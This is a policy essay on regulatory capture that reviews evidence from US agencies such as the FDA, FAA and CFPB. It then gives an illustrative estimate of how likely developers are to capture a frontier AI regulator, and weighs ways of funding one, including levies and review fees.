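When a US agency makes a rule, it normally publishes a draft, invites public comments, and then issues a final version. Researchers can compare the two versions to see whose requests the agency adopted. In 2006 Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee did this for more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. Only comments from businesses influenced the final rules, and their influence grew as businesses' share of the comments rose.

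*Influence and the Administrative Process* (Haeder and Yackee, 2015), a later and larger study, found a similar pattern in more than 1,500 rules reviewed by the White House budget office. Rules were more likely to change during the review if only business groups had lobbied, but not if only public interest groups had.

Businesses also take part in rulemaking more. The Regulatory Review's *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms* describes a study by Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters of 90 Environmental Protection Agency rules on toxic substances. They found that regulated firms wrote the vast majority of the detailed comments and dominated the informal meetings with officials. Groups representing the people the rules protected sent only a few general comments.

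*The Politics of Rulemaking in the United States* (Yackee, 2018) gives reasons for this imbalance. A rule's benefits are usually spread widely while its costs fall on a few industries, which therefore have more reason to respond. Agencies also pay more attention to technical arguments than to moral or personal ones, and businesses can better afford to produce them. In financial regulation, a narrower range of participants takes part as the rules become more technical.

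This influence may not be capture, because the businesses may have had the better argument. An agency that expects complaints might also publish a stricter draft than it wants, so that it has room to compromise. Yackee's own study of 36 Department of Transportation rules found that businesses took part heavily and influenced some rules but did not dominate. Comments from state and local officials may have helped prevent that by giving the department another source of information. Yackee cautions that most of this research finds patterns in existing records, so cause and effect are hard to establish.

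Researchers also disagree about how much comments matter. Some have found few major changes between draft and final rules. In the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*, the political scientist Maraam Dwidar discusses her finding that agencies change rules in response to comments, especially from coalitions of different kinds of organisations. Such coalitions could offset the influence of a single industry. But *Policy Influence*, a dissertation chapter by Devin Judge-Lord, finds that coalitions do better when more members of Congress support them, and that legislators disproportionately support business-led coalitions.

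### Regulators that resist

Stigler's theory does not easily explain why Congress passes laws that powerful industries strongly oppose. In 1980, for example, Congress created the Superfund programme to clean up toxic waste, despite the chemical industry's vehement objections. Moss and Carpenter note that this followed national news coverage of Love Canal, a polluted neighbourhood in New York State. Evidently, a bad enough story can make legislators fear the reaction of millions of people who would not normally organise over a small cost.

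Coal mining offers a similar example from the enforcement of existing law. Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer found that political appointees affect mine safety enforcement, and that mine regulators became more aggressive after highly publicised disasters. Their paper *Conditional Forbearance as an Alternative to Capture* (2014) describes an agency as a chain of superiors and subordinates, with elected politicians at the top. When the people at the top change, or change their minds, inspectors adjust. If the mining companies had fully controlled the agency, neither a new government nor bad publicity should have made much difference.

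Accidents at coal mines fall after a disaster. *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, estimates that in the second year after a disaster, accident rates at mines in the same state fell by between 18 and 80 percent. Productivity fell by 11 percent, and the lost output was worth about two and a half times as much as the added safety. But the study measured what happened in the mines, and owners might have become more careful without any pressure from inspectors. Even if inspectors did get tougher, they may have been too lenient before the disaster. The mining study is therefore stronger evidence against complete capture than against weak capture.

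The legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar compared three US agencies with public health duties that had gained some independence from industry (the Department of Agriculture, the Food and Drug Administration and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention) with the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives, which had much less independence from gun dealers. As Moss and Carpenter summarise his explanation, the more independent agencies had built up their own scientific expertise and alliances with a wide range of groups. The press and health specialists also watched their work closely. *Modeling Partial Agency Autonomy in Public-Health Policymaking*, a related article by Cuéllar, disputes the idea that agencies in rich countries are routinely captured.

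Four agencies are too few to show which of these differences mattered. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention writes few rules that bind companies, so industry has less reason to try to control it. Gun dealers also have allies among the millions of gun owners who vote. Some of the pressure on the firearms bureau may therefore be ordinary democratic politics, as some of it was with offshore drilling before 2010.

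### Why there is no base rate

Nobody seems to have surveyed a representative sample of agencies to find out what share are captured. The legal scholar Richard Posner wrote in 1974 that research on capture "has not been systematic", and in 2006 the economist Ernesto Dal Bó still found evidence on its causes and consequences "scarce". More recent work has added careful studies of particular industries, such as Papadimitri and Wohlschlegel's.

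A list of known cases cannot show how often regulators are captured, because researchers and journalists tend to look for capture after something has gone wrong. Suppose that 10 out of 100 agencies are strongly captured, and that scandals break out at half of these but at only one in ten of the others. There would be 5 scandals at captured agencies and 9 elsewhere. Someone who studied only the agencies with scandals, and diagnosed each one correctly, would conclude that 36 percent of agencies were captured, when the true figure was 10 percent. The list could also understate capture. An agency that quietly keeps competitors out of an industry may never have a scandal, because customers do not know what they are missing.

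Cross-country data have not settled how often regulators are captured. In *The Regulation of Entry* (2002), Simeon Djankov and colleagues compared how hard it was to start a business in different countries. They found no visible public benefit from stricter requirements and concluded that the requirements mainly benefited politicians and bureaucrats. Carpenter and Moss object that the study treated regulation as either serving the public or captured, when most regulation may lie somewhere in between. Rules about opening a business are also weak evidence of whether an agency that checks drugs or aircraft does so honestly.

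Even a proper census would be disputed because, as Wansley observes in *Virtuous Capture*, scholars disagree about which agencies are captured. The Federal Aviation Administration shows why. Reiss (2012), in *The Benefits of Capture*, describes how the agency has, since 1975, waived penalties for most safety problems that airlines and their staff report voluntarily. A cynic would see this as a favour to the airlines, but it produced around 900,000 reports, and fatal accidents became extremely rare over the same decades, although Reiss accepts that other causes may explain the decline.

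The same agency also had an inspector who was very close to senior managers at Southwest Airlines. Staff in the inspector's office let the airline fly aircraft with known problems and warned it of upcoming inspections. In 2007 it emerged that many of the airline's planes had violated a safety directive, and some had cracks from metal fatigue. A census of regulators could reasonably record the agency as captured because of this office, or as a success because of the agency's safety record. Counting each office separately would give yet another rate of capture.

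### Rare, or hard to prove?

Without a count of captured regulators, the most careful general judgement is probably Moss and Carpenter's, that weak capture is nearly everywhere and strong capture is "quite rare". They base this on the research literature and on their book's studies of agencies ranging from the Food and Drug Administration to the Department of Transportation, which found limits on industry influence in each case. But one aim of the book was to learn how agencies resist capture, so they had a reason to include some that had resisted it.

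Posner raises a more basic doubt about whether the word "capture" still means anything. He had in mind older agencies that regulated a single industry and could protect it from competition, many of which have since lost their powers or closed. Moss and Carpenter accept this but prefer a definition broad enough to include corrosive capture. The choice of definition greatly affects any estimate of how common capture is. Capture has become rarer under Posner's narrow definition, because fewer agencies are worth capturing. The broad definition may well include bank lobbying against tighter rules before 2008.

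Strong capture may also seem rare because the three-part test misses some real cases. If investigators could find good evidence of intent in only one in four strongly captured agencies, five proven cases would imply about twenty real ones. Nobody knows the detection rate, and researchers have rarely estimated the benefits, costs and losses that would show whether a case of capture is strong or weak.

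Capture is not inevitable, even if some cases are hidden, because mine inspectors respond to disasters and Congress passes laws over an industry's objections. But since capture is hard to prove, "quite rare" should not be turned into a low percentage and applied to a new agency. An estimate for a particular regulator has to start from its own industry, powers and political support.

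## Estimating the risk for a frontier AI regulator

Suppose Congress sets up a frontier AI regulator as an ordinary federal agency. It depends on Congress for its budget, follows the usual ethics and rule-making laws, and can test models and block their release, but it has no special safeguards against capture. The chance that developers capture it within ten years depends on what they stand to gain, what they can spend, what only they know, and who opposes them.

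### A few rich companies with most of the expertise

In Stigler's theory, an industry gets its way most easily when a few companies each have a lot at stake. Frontier AI fits this description well. According to the Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic are each worth close to $1 trillion. For a company of that size, getting one important model approved a few months earlier could pay for decades of lobbying.

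The small number of frontier developers also helps the regulator. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that it makes their activities fairly easy for legal authorities to observe. But over ten years, the same officials would keep meeting the same company representatives, which is how the relationships that Kwak describes tend to form.

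The regulator would also have to recruit from a small pool of experts. One expert told Wei and colleagues that AI today resembles nuclear energy in the 1950s, because few credible leaders on AI policy are both independent of industry and unlikely to take an industry job after leaving government. The problem may be less severe than this suggests, since even Ball, who is sceptical of a central regulator, concedes that by most accounts the British and American AI safety institutes hired capable people.

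A frontier model is hard to inspect without its developer's help. It consists of an enormous set of numbers, and researchers only partly understand how these produce its behaviour. Inspectors can test the model, but a thorough test requires access to it, a lot of computing power, and information about its training, such as whether the developer trained it on the test questions. Experts told Wei and colleagues that companies withhold this kind of information. One noted that OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. University researchers can't easily make up for this, since many rely on the companies for computing power.

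### Lobbying and election money

AI companies' spending on lobbying has grown quickly. The Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* found that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61 percent more than a year earlier. Gold (2026) reports in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* that Meta spent $5.9 million that quarter, the most of any big technology company. These totals cover everything the companies lobby about, including social media and chip exports, so they overstate how much the companies spend lobbying on AI safety rules.

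OpenAI and Anthropic spend little on lobbying for such rich companies, but banks did not need to spend much either. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI spent $2.22 million and Anthropic $3.53 million, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which cites the Financial Times. Their combined total is slightly more than Citigroup spent in all of 2016.

Much more money has gone into elections. AI developers, executives and investors gave over $180 million to political groups ahead of the November 2026 midterms, according to the Campaign Legal Center. Much of it went to super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The largest AI network, Leading the Future, gets most of its money from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. NOTUS (2026) reports that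 the network and its affiliates raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. A tracker run by the newsletter Citation Needed describes Leading the Future's main aim as a single federal framework that would override stricter state rules.

The industry has not got much for this money so far. White (2026) calculates in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that AI and cryptocurrency super PACs spent $250 million. Crypto accounted for about $170 million, which leaves roughly $80 million for AI. The side these groups backed had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election (White, 2026, *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*). The AI groups' largest general election bet, in South Carolina, also failed (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Leading the Future had done much better in the primaries,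 where CNBC counted 25 winners among the 28 candidates it had backed. But a group can easily raise its success rate by backing candidates who were going to win anyway, which White says the crypto groups did.

Election spending can protect an industry even when its candidates lose. A senator who fears a well-funded opponent may avoid defending the regulator's budget. White attributes much of the crypto groups' leverage in Congress to this kind of fear, and thinks the midterm results have weakened it. Lobbyists can also keep trying to influence the agency directly, whoever wins.

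### Public attention, rivals and opponents

Public attention to AI would make it risky for politicians to be seen helping its developers. In a Gallup poll cited by the Campaign Legal Center, 70 percent of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that by late October only 5 percent of AI groups' direct election spending had gone to contested general election races. Industry observers told Sledge that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become.

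This protection may not extend to technical decisions, or last for ten years. The people in the Gallup poll were mainly worried about the environment and their quality of life. Someone angry about a data centre may never hear that a regulator has accepted a weak test for biological weapons risk. Bernstein's life cycle predicts that public interest will fade. A serious accident could revive it, as disasters have done in coal mining, but by then the regulator would already have failed at its main task.

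Developers also disagree openly about regulation. Anthropic is the main funder of Public First, a network of political groups that supports tighter rules and opposes Leading the Future. Sledge found that the two sides spent a combined $21.3 million on a single New York primary over the candidacy of Alex Bores, a vocal supporter of AI regulation, who lost. According to Fortune (2026), groups that favoured stronger safety rules had spent nearly $28 million on the 2026 elections by late June, and their opponents had spent $22 million.

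Rivalry protects the public only where the companies' interests differ. If one developer got an easy inspection, a competitor would have good reason to complain. But every developer might like faster approvals, more secrecy about its methods and fewer inspectors on its premises, and then none would have much reason to object. Opposition that relies on one company's money could also end if that company changed its mind.

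Organisations without ties to developers have fewer resources. In 2023, industry had hired 85 percent of the Washington lobbyists working on AI, according to figures cited by Wei and colleagues. However, developers also have opponents outside the AI debate. Publishers, doctors' groups and other established interests know how to lobby and may want stricter rules for their own reasons.

### What the AI research shows

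Wei and colleagues interviewed experts about how industry influences US policy on general-purpose AI. In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts named agenda-setting, which means getting officials to focus on certain problems and solutions. For example, companies argue that regulation would make the United States lose an AI race with China, and they publish their own safety policies, which legislators may treat as the starting point for a law. Experts also named direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners (13 interviews), influence through academia (10), companies' control of information (9), the status of technical experts and executives (7), and influence through the media (7).

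These numbers are counts of the interviews in which each channel was raised as important, so they are a poor measure of how much each channel changes policy. The researchers found people through lists, web searches and personal referrals, and contacted nobody then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. They also showed interviewees a table of possible channels, which may have prompted some answers. The United States had no AI regulation to enforce at the time, so the interviews contain little about enforcement, where a new regulator would be most exposed to capture.

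The study is also out of date on political money. In early 2024, only four experts thought donations and gifts were an important channel. A fifth expert said they were likely to become one, which turned out to be right.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) looked for similar channels in 100 news articles and found 249 instances of 27 "capture mechanisms". The list is useful for deciding what to guard against, but many of its entries, such as lobbying and sponsoring events, are only attempts at influence. The count also depends heavily on how the researchers chose the articles. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the 25 articles they took from their own discussions, but in only 3 percent of the 75 they found through a systematic search. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs.

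In *AI safety and regulatory capture*, Metcalf (2025) argues that AI safety has "enormous potential" for capture. He mainly worries that powerful organisations will use safety rules to enrich themselves unjustly. Safety rules are popular with researchers, politicians and the public, and Metcalf thinks too few writers have considered how they could be misused. His warning seems reasonable, because politicians find it hard to vote against something called a safety rule, even one that mostly keeps out competitors. But the potential for capture does not establish how often companies would succeed.

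### Who would try to capture it?

Ball accepts that regulators in complex technical fields find it hard not to defer to the companies, but thinks people worry too much about entry barriers. In recent decades, he writes, the technology industry has been "remarkably unlikely to lobby for regulatory moats". He is more concerned about lawyers, teachers, doctors, media companies and others whose incomes AI threatens, because a central regulator would give them one place to apply pressure. They might, for example, demand that a licensed professional review any AI output that competes with that profession's work.

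By contrast, Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that large technology companies will shape technology-specific rules and use them to entrench themselves, because they are the best-organised group in these debates. Ball's history is weak evidence here, because the companies have seldom had a federal licensing system to exploit. Ball also notes that they have often turned existing regulation to their advantage.

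Only three of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed in early 2024 discussed companies using AI policy against competitors. One said developers were not yet trying to create regulatory barriers because they had not managed to commercialise their products. That reason mostly no longer applies. Another thought such barriers hardly mattered when a single training run could cost a billion dollars, which is still a good argument. A former congressional staffer suggested that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that only their competitors have to spend more.

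Corrosive capture looks like the greater danger. The best-funded political network is trying to prevent strict rules, and training costs already keep most newcomers out. Ball's other interest groups are a real risk, but they would often oppose the developers. A regulator facing several strong lobbies with conflicting demands is harder for any one of them to control, although it may make a series of bad compromises.

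Some critics think that AI safety advocates could capture the regulator, or help someone else to do so. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, compares them to the Baptists in the economists' story of "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, while bootleggers quietly supported the same bans because they made money from them. Similarly, sincere warnings about dangerous AI would give a public justification for rules that a developer wanted because its rivals could not meet them. Citation Needed notes that critics have made a similar charge against Anthropic, suggesting that the policies it supports would benefit its business.

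Safety advocates could also capture a regulator without a developer's help. Many people who want to test models for catastrophic risks already belong to the same professional community, and an agency that hired mainly from it might adopt its outlook. Outside funding could add to that community's influence. One expert told Wei and colleagues that some government posts depend on third-party funding. A wealthy foundation could pay for such posts as easily as a company could.

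The standard of proof for capture by safety advocates is the same as for capture by industry, so a foundation's grant to advocates would show a motive at most. It would be better evidence if the regulator had repeatedly blocked models at the advocates' urging after good tests had shown the models were safe. Safety groups are probably less likely than developers to capture the regulator, because they have less money and don't control the information it needs. They could still capture it if they supplied most of its staff.

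### An illustrative estimate

The following estimate is an illustration, not a forecast. It covers capture by developers only, so including other interests would raise the total. It uses four outcomes, each of which counts if it happens at any point in the ten years:

- **Information dependence:** the regulator relies mainly on developers' own tests and explanations for most of its important decisions.
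- **Cultural capture:** most of its senior staff have come to share the developers' view of the risks, whether or not anyone could prove that the developers planned this.
- **Weak capture:** the developers' deliberate influence costs the public at least a tenth of the regulator's net benefit, but not all of it.
- **Strong capture:** that influence costs the public more than the whole net benefit.

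The first two can occur alongside either kind of capture. A regulator that suffers weak capture and later strong capture counts only as strongly captured.

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of information dependence | 75% | 90% | 95% | Partly data: few developers, and experts' reports of withheld information |
| Chance of cultural capture if dependent | 30% | 50% | 70% | Judgement |
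| Chance of cultural capture if not dependent | 10% | 20% | 30% | Judgement |
| Chance of weak or strong capture if dependent and culturally captured | 60% | 80% | 90% | Judgement |
| The same if dependent but not culturally captured | 30% | 50% | 70% | Partly data: studies of bank lobbying and rule-making |
| The same if not dependent | 15% | 30% | 45% | Judgement |
| Share of captured regulators that are strongly captured | 10% | 20% | 35% | Judgement |

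Even the inputs based partly on data are not measured frequencies. The bank studies, for example, don't show that companies soften enforcement at 50 percent of agencies.

The middle values combine as follows for 1,000 hypothetical regulators like this one. Of these, 900 become dependent on the developers for information and 100 do not. Half of the dependent ones (450) and 20 of the independent ones are culturally captured, 470 in all. Developers capture 80 percent of the 450 regulators that are both dependent and culturally captured (360), half of the other 450 dependent ones (225), and 30 percent of the 100 independent ones (30), for a total of 615. A fifth of those (123) are strongly captured and the other 492 are weakly captured. The remaining 385 regulators avoid both strong and weak capture.

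| Outcome within ten years | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information dependence | 75% | 90% | 95% |
| Cultural capture | 25% | 47% | 68% |
| Weak capture | 21% | 49% | 74% |
| Strong capture | 3% | 12% | 29% |

The low and high figures come from setting every input to the end of its range that gives the lowest or highest result. The inputs are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction, but the true chance could still fall outside these ranges if the model leaves out something important.

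The estimated chance of strong capture depends most on the share of captured regulators that are strongly captured, which is also the input with the least evidence. Raising that share from 20 to 35 percent would raise the chance from 12 to about 22 percent, and lowering it to 10 percent would reduce the chance to about 6 percent. The right share depends partly on how far false assurance leads people to drop their own precautions.

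Changing the other inputs has less effect. If public attention faded and developers captured 70 rather than 50 percent of the dependent regulators that did not share their outlook, the chance of strong capture would be about 14 percent. If the regulator's chance of becoming dependent were 50 rather than 90 percent, perhaps because it had its own laboratory, the chance of weak or strong capture would fall from about 62 to 48 percent, and the chance of strong capture alone would fall to just under 10 percent. This last estimate may understate the value of independent information, because in the model, strong capture makes up the same share of all captures whether or not the regulator can check what it is told. A regulator that runs its own tests is probably more likely to notice a dangerous AI system before regulatory mistakes become serious.

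Expert opinion can be compared with the estimate only roughly. The experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed mostly saw no capture yet, but they were discussing a debate over future rules, while the estimate covers ten years of a working regulator. Moss and Carpenter's view that weak capture is common and strong capture rare agrees with the estimate, but it is not independent support because it was one reason for setting the share of strong capture as low as 20 percent.

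## Choosing who pays for the regulator

Companies that cannot persuade a regulator's staff may still be able to shrink its budget, leaving it without the laboratory and testers it needs to check developers' claims.

Who pays for a regulator and who decides how much it may spend are separate choices. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, collects fees on share trades that roughly cover its costs, but Congress still sets its budget every year. Charging companies therefore doesn't by itself protect a regulator from politicians or from companies that lobby those politicians.

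### Who can threaten the budget

| Source of money | Who can threaten it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Annual appropriation | Congress, the president, and anyone who can sway them | Cut or freeze the budget, attach conditions, or let it lapse |
| Compulsory levy fixed in law | Congress, usually after companies lobby together | Amend the law, or let it expire if it has an end date |
| Fee per application | Each applicant, especially the most frequent | Submit fewer, later or combined applications |
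| Voluntary contributions | Every contributor | Stop paying, or attach conditions |
| Independent public source, such as a central bank's earnings | Congress and the officials who control access to the money | Change the law, decline to draw the money, or dispute the right to it |

A regulator funded by an annual appropriation is easy to weaken quietly. A legislator who would never vote to abolish AI safety tests can vote to freeze the budget of the office that runs them. Legislators can also attach conditions, called riders, to a spending bill to forbid an agency from taking specific actions.

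Fees can remove this threat. *Agency Finance in the Age of Executive Government* (DeMuth and Greve, 2016) gives the example of the US immigration service, which covers nearly its whole budget from application fees. When President Obama changed immigration policy in November 2014, opponents in Congress, many of whom thought the new policy was unconstitutional, announced that they would block him with a rider, but the service had almost no appropriation to attach one to. Funding an AI regulator this way would make it harder for developers' lobbyists to get its budget cut, but also harder for elected politicians to correct it.

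Another weakness of fees per application is that much of a regulator's work has no applicant to charge. The immigration service's $985 green card fee also had to help pay for asylum cases, which brought in nothing. Similarly, an AI regulator funded by fees for reviewing models would have to use those fees to pay for surprise inspections and accident investigations. In the Hawaii State Legislature's *Testimony on House Bill No. 803* (2011), opponents of a plan to replace the assured funding of the state's bank regulator with fees warned that its income would become unpredictable.

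Voluntary contributions are the weakest option. Everyone at the regulator knows which companies could stop paying, so a contributor can influence it without making a threat.

US bank regulators come closest to having an independent source of money. Zaring (2023), in *The Corporatist Foundations of Financial Regulation*, explains that most of them are funded by fees they charge banks, and the Federal Reserve by its own earnings. This weakens the control that Congress and the White House have over them. Zaring thinks such independence arguably helps regulators stay strict during a boom, when bank lobbyists push for leniency. But he also describes bank regulation as secretive and collaborative, and finds that banks almost never sue their regulators. A regulator can evidently have a secure budget and still be very close to the industry.

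An AI regulator has no portfolio of government bonds to fund its work. Congress could give it an endowment, but if the regulator spent 4 percent of that each year, an annual budget of $200 million would require $5 billion at the start.

Levies are common elsewhere. *Who Pays for Banking Supervision?* (Masciandaro, Nieto and Prast, 2007) sorted countries by whether taxpayers, banks or both paid for bank supervision. The journal version, which covers 90 supervisors, finds that separate financial authorities are more likely to charge banks a levy, while central banks are more likely to use public money. Such surveys show that levies are workable, but not whether supervisors funded by them are more lenient.

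### Do regulators go easier on companies that pay more?

There is very little causal evidence on how a regulator's funding source affects capture. Nobody seems to have compared two otherwise similar safety regulators, one funded by a levy and the other by appropriations, and measured how far industry captured each. Governments rarely change only the source of an agency's money. Basic figures are also hard to find in the United States, where DeMuth and Greve report that no part of the federal government publishes systematic accounts of the revenue agencies raise and how they use it.

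The most direct test comes from banking. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency charges each national bank according to its size. OCC's *Assessment of Fees* sets out the formula for the half-yearly charge:

fee = C + (assets − E) × D

E is the bottom of the bank's size bracket, C is the charge for a bank of exactly that size, and D is the rate on every dollar of assets above E. D changes from one bracket to the next. If it falls from $60 to $50 per million dollars of assets at the start of a new bracket, the regulator earns more from an extra million dollars of assets at a bank just below that size than at one just above it, though the two banks may be nearly identical.

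Kisin and Manela (2014), in *Funding and Incentives of Regulators*, used differences in fees created by the fee schedules to separate the effect of a bank's fees from the effects of its other characteristics. They found that regulators were more lenient toward banks that brought in more revenue, and that these banks borrowed more and took more risk. If this is right, a regulator's need to fund its own budget can be enough to make it lenient, even without a bribe or a friendly lawyer.

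The finding calls for some caution because other rules can also change at particular bank sizes, and a bank's borrowing is only an indirect sign of how strictly its examiners treat it. The paper has also never appeared in a journal, and Manela's *Working papers* page still listed it in August 2025.

The collapse of Washington Mutual in September 2008 is a more familiar example but harder to interpret. The bank supplied between 12 and 15 percent of the revenue of its regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision. A Senate investigation found that examiners had recorded more than 500 serious deficiencies at the bank over five years, but the office did little to make the bank fix them. The consultancy Federal Financial Analytics had warned earlier that mergers could make the office and the national bank regulator depend too heavily on a few very large payers, although it saw no evidence of leniency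 at the time. The office's dependence on Washington Mutual's fees may explain why it did so little, but so may its general preference for light supervision.

A bank could also deprive its regulator of revenue by changing supervisors. According to the OCC's *Public Information*, a national bank that left the national system by the reporting date owed nothing for the next half-year. A frontier developer could not do this if there were only one federal regulator, which is a reason to expect a smaller effect in AI. But an AI regulator would have only a handful of payers, and the largest would probably supply far more than 15 percent of its budget.

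### Drug-review fees and deadlines

In 1992, after years of complaints about slow approvals, Congress let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charge drug companies for reviewing their products. In return, the FDA accepted deadlines for its decisions. Industry fees now supply about half of the agency's budget and about two-thirds of its spending on human drugs. Critics said from the start that the law created a dangerous conflict of interest, as Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) recounts.

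The drug industry has leverage over the FDA's budget because Congress has to renew the fees that companies pay the agency every five years. Before each renewal, the FDA negotiates with the industry over how much companies will pay and how fast the agency will work. If Congress didn't renew the fees, the FDA would lose a large part of its reviewing staff. A single company has little leverage, since withholding one application would barely affect the budget.

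The fees have not made the FDA independent of Congress either. During the government shutdown of October and November 2025, it could not accept new drug applications that required a fee, because Congress had not passed the annual law that lets the agency collect fees.

The average drug review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. In 1997 Congress shortened the deadline for standard reviews to 10 months and kept the deadline for priority drugs at 6 months. The FDA promised to meet these deadlines for 90 percent of applications.

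Much of the increase in the FDA's review speed probably came from hiring. In 2003 Daniel Carpenter and three colleagues found that reviews became faster as the agency's reviewing staff grew, and that it made little difference whether fees or taxes paid the salaries. Congress could perhaps have achieved most of the same increase by funding the staff with taxes instead.

Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn studied new drugs that the FDA had reviewed between 1950 and 2004, and reported in 2008 that once the deadlines existed, approvals bunched in the weeks just before them. Compared with other drugs, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of a later withdrawal by the manufacturer for safety reasons, and 4.4 times the odds of a later "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind. Withdrawals are rare, so the first figure is imprecise, and the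 data were consistent with anything from 1.3 to about 28 times.

FDA officials replied that the data contained errors and that the pattern was no longer statistically significant once these were corrected. Carpenter and his co-authors revised their data but stood by the main conclusion. In 2012 he and three other political scientists published a fuller analysis, which again linked approvals just before a deadline to more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. They also found signs that the deadlines had cut short the final stage of deliberation.

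Difficult applications take longer to review, so some of the drugs that reached the deadline may have been riskier to begin with. But later research makes it more plausible that rushing causes some of the harm. In 2021 the economists Lauren Cohen, Umit Gurun and Danielle Li found that drug regulators in several countries approved unusually many drugs in December, at the ends of months and before major holidays, and that drugs approved in these rushes were associated with more serious side effects. No fee depends on finishing before a holiday, so this looks like an effect of time pressure alone.

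It is much harder to say whether the fees themselves made drugs less safe. Ernst Berndt and colleagues found in 2005 that manufacturers had withdrawn drugs approved after 1992 at about the same rate as earlier ones. Cassie Frank and colleagues found in 2014 that the later drugs had more withdrawals and black-box warnings combined. Neither comparison can isolate the effect of the fees, because the deadlines were introduced at the same time, and the drugs and the monitoring of side effects were also changing.

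An AI regulator could charge developers without promising them a decision by a certain date. If Congress wants a deadline anyway, it should let the regulator extend it when a test result is worrying, and it should not let a model be released automatically when the regulator misses the deadline. Otherwise a developer could benefit from submitting a complicated model late or answering questions slowly.

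### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

In 2010, after the financial crisis, Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to protect borrowers and other customers of financial companies. It expected those companies to fight the new agency, so it protected the agency's budget unusually well. Each quarter, the bureau's director asks the Federal Reserve for the money the bureau needs, up to a yearly cap. The 2010 law set that cap at 12 percent of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation.

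For more than a decade this worked roughly as Congress had intended. Opponents in later Congresses could not cut the bureau's budget through the annual spending bills. Payday lenders' trade associations challenged the arrangement in court, and an appeals court ruled it unconstitutional in 2022. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in May 2024 by seven votes to two.

The most damaging threat came from inside the bureau. In February 2025 Russell Vought, whom President Trump had made acting director, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter because it already had about $712 million. He also told staff to stop almost all their work. The law protected the director's right to request money but did little to ensure that the director would request it.

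That July, Congress cut the cap from 12 to 6.5 percent in a budget law that needed only a simple majority in the Senate. The cut reduced the most the bureau could request for the year from about $823 million to about $446 million. In November the Justice Department argued that the Federal Reserve could pay the bureau only out of profits, and the Fed had been running at a loss. A federal judge rejected this argument at the end of December, and in January 2026 Vought requested $145 million.

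None of this proves capture, because although lenders had wanted a weaker bureau for years, voters had also elected a president and a Congress who were openly hostile to it. Insulated funding protected the bureau from a hostile majority that could act only through the annual spending bills, but not from a majority willing to rewrite the law or from the bureau's own head.

A levy for an AI regulator could avoid some of these weaknesses. Legislators could make the payments automatic, so that no director had to request them, and state explicitly in the law that they do not depend on anyone's profits. They could also require a minimum number of inspections and tests each year, which would give courts a specific duty to enforce if a director refused to spend the money.

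### A levy on five developers

Suppose the regulator costs $200 million a year and Congress requires five developers, A to E, to pay for it. Each developer pays in proportion to its size:

developer's levy = $200 million × (developer's size ÷ combined size of all five)

The law could measure a company's size by the computing power it uses to train models or by its revenue from AI.

| Developer | Share of computing power | Levy | Share of AI revenue | Levy |
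|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | $80 million | 25% | $50 million |
| B | 25% | $50 million | 40% | $80 million |
| C | 20% | $40 million | 20% | $40 million |
| D | 10% | $20 million | 10% | $20 million |
| E | 5% | $10 million | 5% | $10 million |

Revenue and computing power both have problems as a basis for charging companies. Companies already report revenue in audited accounts, but one that builds AI into its search engine or office software could claim that very little of its revenue comes from AI. A company could also train a very powerful model, use it only internally and earn nothing from it directly. A charge based on computing power would cover that case, and it is closer to what the regulator is worried about. But the regulator would have to check the companies' figures, and developers would argue over which training runs should count.

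Under the fixed levy, A has little direct leverage even though it pays 40 percent of the budget. If A halves its training, its share of the smaller total falls to 25 percent and its levy to $50 million. The other four together pay $30 million more, so the regulator still receives $200 million. Those four would also have a good reason to report A if it was hiding computing power. A could refuse to pay, but it would owe the levy as a legal debt, and the regulator could draw on a reserve while it collected.

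Charging a fee per model would give A more power. Suppose the regulator reviews 20 models a year at $10 million each, and A submits eight of them. If A combines its updates and submits only four, the regulator loses $40 million in fees. Its costs fall by much less, because it still needs its laboratory and most of its staff. If each review adds $3 million to its costs, the regulator saves $12 million and is left $28 million short, or 14 percent of its budget.

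A would probably not delay an important model just to hurt the regulator, since the delay could cost it far more than $10 million. But combining minor updates would cost little, and A might do it simply to save on fees. The regulator would then have a financial reason to please its biggest customer. A flat fee could also make it harder for start-ups to enter the market.

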